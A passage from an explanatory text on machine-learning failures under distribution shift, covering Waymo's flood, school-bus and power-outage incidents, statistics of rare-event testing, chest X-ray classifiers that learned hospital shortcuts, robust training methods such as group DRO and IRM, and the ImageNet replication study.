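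Recognition therefore worked, at least in part. The word "potentially" matters, though, because a water surface hides its depth. If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 1%. On a fast road, a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. If that makes the stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%. A car would slow down and keep going if it underestimated the depth or if its threshold was too high. The recall report does not show which happened, since Waymo left the field for the cause blank. It also does not state whether a learned model or a written rule chose the speed.

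The software had flagged the deep water but did not stop the car, so "out of distribution" explains at most part of the failure. Deep water on a fast road is surely rare in driving data, and this is the only incident in the recall's chronology, even though the recall covers software dating back to March 2022. But a statistical detector of unfamiliar input might only have added a second warning.

### Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

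US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do this. NHTSA said the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

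Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions.

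In these cases the software had recognised the bus well enough to stop or begin stopping. It then wrongly predicted what the bus would do next and prioritised clearing the way over staying put. Waymo's fix reversed that priority. The company does not state whether the new prediction method was a learned model, although such components often are.

Stopped school buses are an everyday sight in Austin, so the scene was hardly out of distribution. But Waymo may have created a distribution shift inside its own software, between the part that makes predictions and the features for priority vehicles that receive them. Those features caused no known trouble with the old predictions but began to misfire when they received new ones.

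Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the Austin district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, because a person rather than the software misidentified what the car had stopped for. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed the incident from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that names no probable cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended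 stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents show that the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count runs to autumn 2026, it also covers some 35 school weeks after the fix, so about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had not changed.

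### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced these checks in its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

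In a filing to the utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times, whereas SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. People had to fetch cars at least 63 times.

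The jam caused problems for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

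Dark traffic lights were familiar to each car, but an unusual number of cars met them at once, which no single car's sensors could have detected. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", apparently rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems the better diagnosis, although a recogniser with more confidence at dark intersections would have sent fewer requests. Waymo does not explain what triggers a request or whether a learned model is involved.

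### How remote help runs out

Remote help is a form of abstention, in which the car passes a decision to a person instead of making it. This works as long as few cars need help at the same time. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing in March 2026.

Such a system can quickly become overloaded, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose all 70 assistants are on duty for the 829 cars in the outage area, and each answer takes one minute. If a car normally drives for 20 minutes between requests, about 40 assistants are busy at any moment and requests are answered almost at once. If the outage cuts the driving time between requests to five minutes, the assistants can't keep up. They can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 11.8 minutes. It spends five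 of those minutes driving, nearly six waiting and one being answered, so more than half the cars are standing still at any moment.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stationary robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that handles each car separately. Remote help also needs a working mobile network. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and an earthquake or a fire could do the same when the streets most need to be clear.

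Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as without power. Cars in a marked region need remote assistance less often. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes a Waymo manager as saying that these cars don't need to contact it at all. The changes should help in the next power cut, but in another kind of emergency the cars would again depend on the number of assistants. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

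### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that learning to drive safely is hard because safety-critical events are so infrequent that most driving data contain no information about them. The scarcity makes the training signal noisy as well as small. Suppose a fraction $p$ of driving moments are critical, and only these push the model towards safer behaviour, each by an amount $g$. Averaged over $n$ recorded moments, the push has a mean of $pg$ and a standard deviation of $g\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The noise relative to the signal is therefore

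$$\frac{g\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{pg} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pn}}$$

If one moment in a million is critical, the noise in a million recorded moments is as large as the signal. Reducing the noise to 10% of the signal takes 100 million moments. When improvements to the cars make critical events ten times rarer, the next improvement needs ten times as much data.

Liu and Feng mainly suggest concentrating training on the critical moments and leaving out the uninformative ones. This saves much computation, but like weighting, it adds no new examples of a rare hazard such as a flooded high-speed road.

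Rarity is also distinct from difficulty, since a model may find a rare scene easy and a common one hard. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the two separately, in a study of navigation on foot through city streets. The curse of rarity plausibly explains the flood failure, because a company might drive for years without meeting a flooded road. It is a poor explanation for the school bus failures, because Waymo's cars can meet school buses on any school day.

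### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Rarity makes testing as difficult as training. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a company must drive far enough that a fleet with rate $\lambda$ would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

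$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not happened in $n$ trials, its rate is probably below $3/n$.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to the rate of deaths on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the end of 2025, Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average US driver would have about a one-in-three chance of causing no deaths over 100 million miles, so the absence of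 deaths at that distance would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than the average driver.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, but software releases can change it. The August 2025 release introduced a fault in how the cars behaved around school buses, and no number of miles driven with earlier versions could have revealed it. A company can apply evidence from an old version to a new one only if it has reason to believe that the relevant behaviour has not changed.

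A small test can miss a rare failure. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature quotes an official who lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, after which there were "another two or three violations". Suppose a car mishandles one bus in 100. It would have a 61% chance of completing a test of 50 encounters without a mistake, and it would take about 300 encounters without a mistake to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Those encounters would also have to resemble real ones, with traffic and children.

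### Restricting where and when the cars drive

A company can also keep its cars away from situations they handle badly. Engineers call the set of permitted roads, hours and weather conditions the operational design domain. On the day of the flood incident, long before it had a permanent software fix, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with an elevated risk of flooding. These restrictions reduce service, including on days when the roads turn out to be dry.

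Waymo's freeway driving shows both the value of such limits and the difficulty of lifting them. In 2026 the company restricted its cars from freeways after incidents around construction zones. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo began to update the software on 16 June and to return to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report from NHTSA (2026). The update was apparently not enough. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy.

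Limits work best for hazards that are easy to predict. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off times until the company could show that the cars would obey the law. Those times are known in advance, so the limit would probably have prevented many of the later violations. Waymo refused because it believed its software fix was sufficient. Power cuts are harder to predict, so an operator can only react quickly when one happens.

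### Simulating rare scenes

Simulation can supply rare events in any quantity. Suppose a dangerous flood occurs once in a million miles and a car mishandles one flood in ten. The car would have to drive about a billion miles on real roads to fail 100 times. A simulator can present 1,000 floods and produce about 100 failures, which is enough to estimate the car's failure rate in floods to within about 10% of its true value. Multiplying that rate by the frequency of floods, which still has to come from real records, gives the number of failures per mile.

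Older simulators needed artists and engineers to build each scene. A generative world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes unfold and produces new sensor data step by step in response to the car's actions. Waymo announced one in February 2026, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's version produces camera images and laser-scanner data. Its demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant on the road. Because Genie 3 learned from a wide range of video, Waymo's version can simulate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

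A generated scene may look right but still be wrong in ways that matter to a car. In a flood, the car's decision depends on the depth of the water, how laser pulses reflect from its surface and how much grip the tyres keep. If the generated data get these wrong, the car may learn to stop for puddles or to drive into deep water. The 10% estimate above has the same weakness, since it measures failures in simulated floods. Such errors can be large, as they were in the weather study, where the generated rainstorms came out too wet.

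Engineers must also know what to simulate. A world model that reproduces what one car sees could generate thousands of dark intersections without revealing the backlog in San Francisco, which arose because hundreds of cars shared a limited staff. A simple model of the queue, with no generated images, would have been more useful.

### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

Waymo tells its critics that its cars crash much less often than people do. At the San Francisco hearing, a company representative claimed that they had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse in the city than human drivers would have had. That can be true even if the cars also fail in the ways described above. If robotaxis avoid 80 of every 100 crashes that human drivers would have had and add five of a kind that people rarely cause, they still have 25 crashes instead of 100.

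The most detailed published version is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo. They counted the company's crashes above a given severity, regardless of who was at fault, and divided by the miles driven without a person at the wheel. For the human rate, they used police records and mileage estimates from the same cities, adjusted for the areas where Waymo's cars drive. They also corrected for injury crashes never reported to the police. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which agrees with the "12 times fewer" that Waymo's chief safety officer claimed during the school bus recall.

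One objection is that a company is grading itself against a human benchmark that depends on estimates. For example, if a third of injury crashes never reach the police, correcting for them multiplies the human rate by 1.5. Without that correction, an advantage of 80% would shrink to 70%, which is still large, so this estimate alone can't account for the robotaxis' advantage. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a robotaxi might beat it without matching a careful driver in a modern car. Koopman has long stressed that the injury results don't show whether robotaxis reduce deaths, because they have driven too few miles to tell.

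There is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than the average driver on the roads and in the conditions studied. This finding does not necessarily apply to freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers only after the study period. The comparison also counts only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour that led to the school bus recall, and a stationary car that delays an ambulance has not crashed, so neither problem affects the published rates.

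## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned which hospital took the picture

A chest X-ray classifier can fail on an ordinary case of a common disease just because the X-ray comes from a hospital outside its training data. The classifier is a neural network that takes in an X-ray and gives a score for each of several diseases. Its training labels usually come from software that scans radiologists' written reports.

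Researchers often evaluate these classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A pneumonia classifier at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed to be the first test of whether such networks work at outside hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. These are the AUCs on patients the networks had not seen in training:

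| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on X-rays from only NIH or only Mount Sinai did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

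The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it was no better than the network trained only on that hospital's images. In about 73% of the pairs that the pooled AUC compares, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right. Zech and colleagues found that this rule alone has an AUC of 0.861.

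A network can easily learn to identify the hospital that took a chest X-ray. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves, probably because of differences in processing that people would not notice.

A hospital may be identifiable from an image even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site of a brain scan can be recovered even from networks that have not yet been pretrained. To test whether diagnosis depended on the hospital, Zech and colleagues varied only the link between hospital and disease. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739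 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

This is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict the disease. The harm in Indiana is less certain, since the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Shortcuts may not explain all the losses in the table. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its labels counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so the label meant something different there.

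### Why training prefers shortcuts

Suppose 80% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 5% at hospital B. A rule that uses only the hospital marker predicts pneumonia for every patient at A and none at B. It is right for 80% of A's patients and 95% of B's, so its accuracy is 87.5% on a test set with equal numbers from each hospital, without using any information about the lungs. If the share of patients with pneumonia at A falls to 10%, the rule's accuracy there also falls to 10%.

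Another rule uses only the lungs, and is right for 85% of patients with pneumonia and 85% of those without it. It therefore scores 85% at any hospital, which is less than the marker scores on the training data. The rule that scores highest on that data, at 90%, combines the two. It follows the lungs at A but always answers "no pneumonia" at B, where even a patient with abnormal-looking lungs has only a 23% chance of pneumonia. If an outbreak then gives half of B's patients pneumonia, the combined rule will miss all of them.

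Training favours the marker because using it lowers the loss. The marker is also easier to learn, since it looks much the same in thousands of images, while pneumonia varies in position, size and density. Nothing in the data identifies the shortcut as wrong, because the label records only whether the patient has pneumonia, not which part of the image shows it.

A shortcut can also slow the learning of real signs of disease. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, each example pushes the model's score in proportion to $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for disease and 0 otherwise. For a patient with the disease, the size of this difference is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.01 once a shortcut has raised $p$ to 0.99, so the signs of disease in that patient's X-ray then have a fiftieth of the influence on training.

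### COVID-19 detectors

Early COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case. Their developers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), combining 112,120 negative images from NIH with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers. They also built a second dataset from hospitals in Spain's Valencia region, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

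DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from each of two datasets, then tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset but fell to 0.70 and 0.76 on the other, so the networks lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing. Performance also dropped for simpler networks, and when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. A difference in what the datasets label as positive is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

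DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The estimated chance that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. The estimate for the infected patient fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the only feature the network used. Other tests suggested that the networks also picked up some real signs in the lungs.

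An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both the training and test data, a classifier can do well on the external test for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from detecting the disease. They inferred this from several experiments and did not measure the share directly.

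Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four COVID-19 collections. It found differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. In the Physics World interview *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

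### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A network could have classified the COVID-19 data without error by recognising either the disease or the source of each image. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained networks that differed only in their random starting values. In one test, the networks detected diabetic eye disease about equally well on familiar images, but their performance varied much more on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

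In the COVID-19 results, the AUC also varied more between training runs on the other dataset (standard deviation 0.04 to 0.05) than on familiar data (0.003 to 0.006). Part of this difference is unavoidable, because scores close to 1 have little room to vary, and the runs also used different random splits of the data.

When two solutions fit the data equally well, chance may decide which one a model learns. Because of this underspecification, a model can learn a shortcut even if training does not favor shortcuts. Developers need tests on which the two solutions would give different results, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner or images with swapped markers.

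### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report very different drops in performance when classifiers are tested at a new hospital. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, had AUCs of 0.76–0.89 on new Boston images and 0.50–0.58 on images from Stanford. But in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, the AUCs of networks trained on MIMIC-CXR fell by only 2.3–2.7 percentage points on Stanford images, and by as little as 0.9 points on NIH images. Some of these networks started from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model trained on unlabelled pictures.

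The amount of training data may be part of the explanation. Rafferty and Rajan had about 36,000 Boston images before setting some aside for testing. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes nearly the same experiment as the study with small losses, and it lists 153,255 images for training. The two groups also prepared their images differently. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that what the networks had learned about an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs was useless at Stanford. Even the networks of Zech and colleagues did much better than that at new hospitals, so shortcuts alone seem an unlikely cause.

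Small drops in AUC also occur with other kinds of scan. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a chest CT classifier whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 and a prostate cancer detector whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Six studies are too few to show what is typical.

A classifier can have a good AUC and still fail dangerously, because AUC measures only how well it ranks patients. To make a diagnosis, it also needs a threshold above which it reports the disease. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. One was a DenseNet-121, the design also used by Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues. Its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose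 from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because panels of radiologists had labeled the images more accurately.

With the thresholds chosen at NIH, however, the share of patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) that the network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one of 121 cases) at Stanford. The network still ranked them well above other patients, but nearly all the scores of patients with oedema were below the threshold. New thresholds could fix much of this without retraining if the hospital has enough labelled images to choose them.

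General-purpose medical models, which developers pretrain on large collections of data and then adapt to many tasks, also carry information about the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether the medical centre could be predicted from the internal representations of models for microscope images of tissue. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that all ten models in that study strongly represented the centre, and that their errors were associated with features shared by images from the same centre.

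Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from signs of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to find the tube instead of the collapse. It would then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared classification with and without a chest tube in the image. RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, scored about 0.94 with a tube and 0.38–0.52 without one. BiomedCLIP, a broader biomedical model, scored 0.84–0.86 with a tube and 0.47–0.50 without one. These gaps are consistent with reliance on the tube, but patients with tubes may also have more severe disease that is easier to see.

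*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) used each patient's clinical context before the X-ray to estimate how likely they were to have a disease. When the researchers matched or reweighted patients so that this estimate no longer predicted the label, the classifiers did worse. Part of the classifiers' apparent skill therefore depended on the link between a patient's history and the diagnosis, which the doctor ordering the X-ray may already know about.

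Developers often suggest heatmaps as a safeguard, since heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer. DeGrave and colleagues used them successfully to look for shortcuts in a whole model, but heatmaps seem much less useful for catching individual mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues found that adding a measure of how much the heatmap concentrated on the chest never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC. The model's confidence worked better. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's positive findings in Hanoi reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

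### Training for the worst group

Other remedies change what training minimises. Divide the training data into groups, and let $R_g(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on group $g$ and $q_g$ the group's share of the data. Ordinary training minimises

$$\min_f \sum_g q_g R_g(f)$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) developed for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

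$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

In practice, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to groups with a high loss and then adjusts the model. The following table gives the error rates of the three rules from the example, with separate groups for patients with and without pneumonia:

| Rule | A, pneumonia | A, no pneumonia | B, pneumonia | B, no pneumonia | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
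| Lungs only | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Combined | 15% | 15% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ordinary training selects the combined rule, while group DRO selects the rule that uses only the lungs, but this depends on how the developer defines the groups. If each hospital is a single group, the combined rule has an error of 15% at A and 5% at B, which does not lead group DRO to reject it.

A model's loss on any mixture of the groups is at most its loss on the worst group, so group DRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but not against images from a third hospital with a different scanner. A large network can also fit every training example perfectly, in which case every group has zero training loss and group DRO has no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO improved results on new images from the worst group only with strong regularisation, which limits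 how closely a network fits its training data.

### Looking for stable features

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same at every site. One part of the model, $\Phi$, turns the image into features, and another part, $w$, turns the features into a prediction. With $R_e$ as the average loss at site $e$, the objective is

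$$\min_{\Phi,w} \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition requires the same $w$ to be the best way to use the features at every site. Suppose two hospitals have equal shares of pneumonia patients, but one uses its portable X-ray machine mainly for the sickest patients and the other uses it for everyone on certain wards. The word "portable" on an image then predicts pneumonia at only the first hospital. No single way of using that word is best at both hospitals, so the condition excludes it, but it allows a sign in the lungs that is equally reliable at both.

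IRM does not solve the earlier example. Marker A appears only at hospital A and marker B only at hospital B, so the combined rule can be optimal at both sites and meet IRM's condition. A rule that uses only the lungs fails the condition, because abnormal lungs mean a 96% chance of pneumonia at A and a 23% chance at B. A developer would first have to equalise the share of pneumonia patients at the two hospitals. The marker would then predict nothing, so using it would not improve predictions under ordinary training either. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on equal shares scored about the same in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on.

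### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared fourteen training methods, including group DRO and IRM, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained each method on some domains, tested it on one they had left out, and tuned every method with the same effort. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Many of the gains in earlier papers had probably come from weaker baselines or from using the test domain to choose settings.

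Later comparisons mostly agreed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested realistic shifts, including tissue slides from new hospitals, and found that methods designed to handle such shifts generally did no better than ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) found no significant gains on medical images. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) had more success, raising scores on DomainBed by an average of 1.6 points by averaging a network's parameters over many training steps.

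These results are consistent with the successes of group DRO, which helps most when the developer knows which groups matter and has examples of each. DomainBed instead tests models on a domain absent from training. For a hospital outside the training data, more varied images and better pretraining currently look more promising than a different training objective.

### One model for every hospital, or one for each

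Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, object to the demand that a model work everywhere. A hospital needs a model that works for its own patients, and local knowledge can help. In the example, the combined rule is more accurate than one that uses only the lungs, as long as the shares of pneumonia stay the same. Doctors also consider how common a disease is locally, and would be wrong to ignore it. Retraining on local images or choosing local thresholds might therefore serve patients better than searching for one model that suits every hospital.

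But X-rays from a single hospital contain shortcuts too. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the differences in the images only after checking them by hand.

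Conditions also change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic. The classifier's AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

Local testing can also require many labelled images. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases, and a hospital wants to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. It needs about $1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.05^2 \approx 246$ patients with pneumonia. If 1% of its X-rays show the disease, as in the Indiana data, the hospital must label about 24,600 images to find that many. A large hospital may be able to do this, but a small one would probably have to share a model with others, and might not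 notice when the model stops working.

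## Models trained on web-scale data: how far more data helps

Developers pretrain the largest AI models on much broader data than they use for X-ray classifiers. The training data can include hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or a large part of the public internet's text, so little that a user shows these models should be completely new. On an optimistic view, failures on unfamiliar inputs will fade as datasets grow, because fewer inputs will be unfamiliar. A less optimistic view is that more data makes more inputs familiar but still leaves a tail of rare cases that the training doesn't cover.

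Images are the best place to start, because researchers can control which pictures a model trains on.

### A new test set for old classifiers

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training. For almost a decade it was the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers to select suitable ones using the original instructions.

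Every classifier did worse on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images the random error is about one percentage point, so chance cannot explain this. Another suspect was overfitting, since researchers had spent years tuning their models on the same test images. In that case the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained little on fresh images. But they gained more. In percentages, the accuracies followed the line

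$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

so each point of progress on the old test set came with 1.11 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. They recorded what share of workers picked each image for its category. On a test set where that share averaged 73%, close to the original's 71%, accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original. On a set of the images workers picked most often (93% on average), it was 2 points higher. Both sets came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the researchers checked the labels of both by hand. The way images were selected, a detail few researchers would report, therefore changed accuracy by 14 points.

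A small model shows how a change in difficulty can produce such a line. Give each image a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and give each classifier a skill $s$. Let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over all images, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

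With $\sigma = 1$, raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1.35 from 83.0% to 72.6%, and that of one with a skill of 0.2 from 55.6% to 41.6%. These figures are fairly close to the real ones for the best classifier and AlexNet. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

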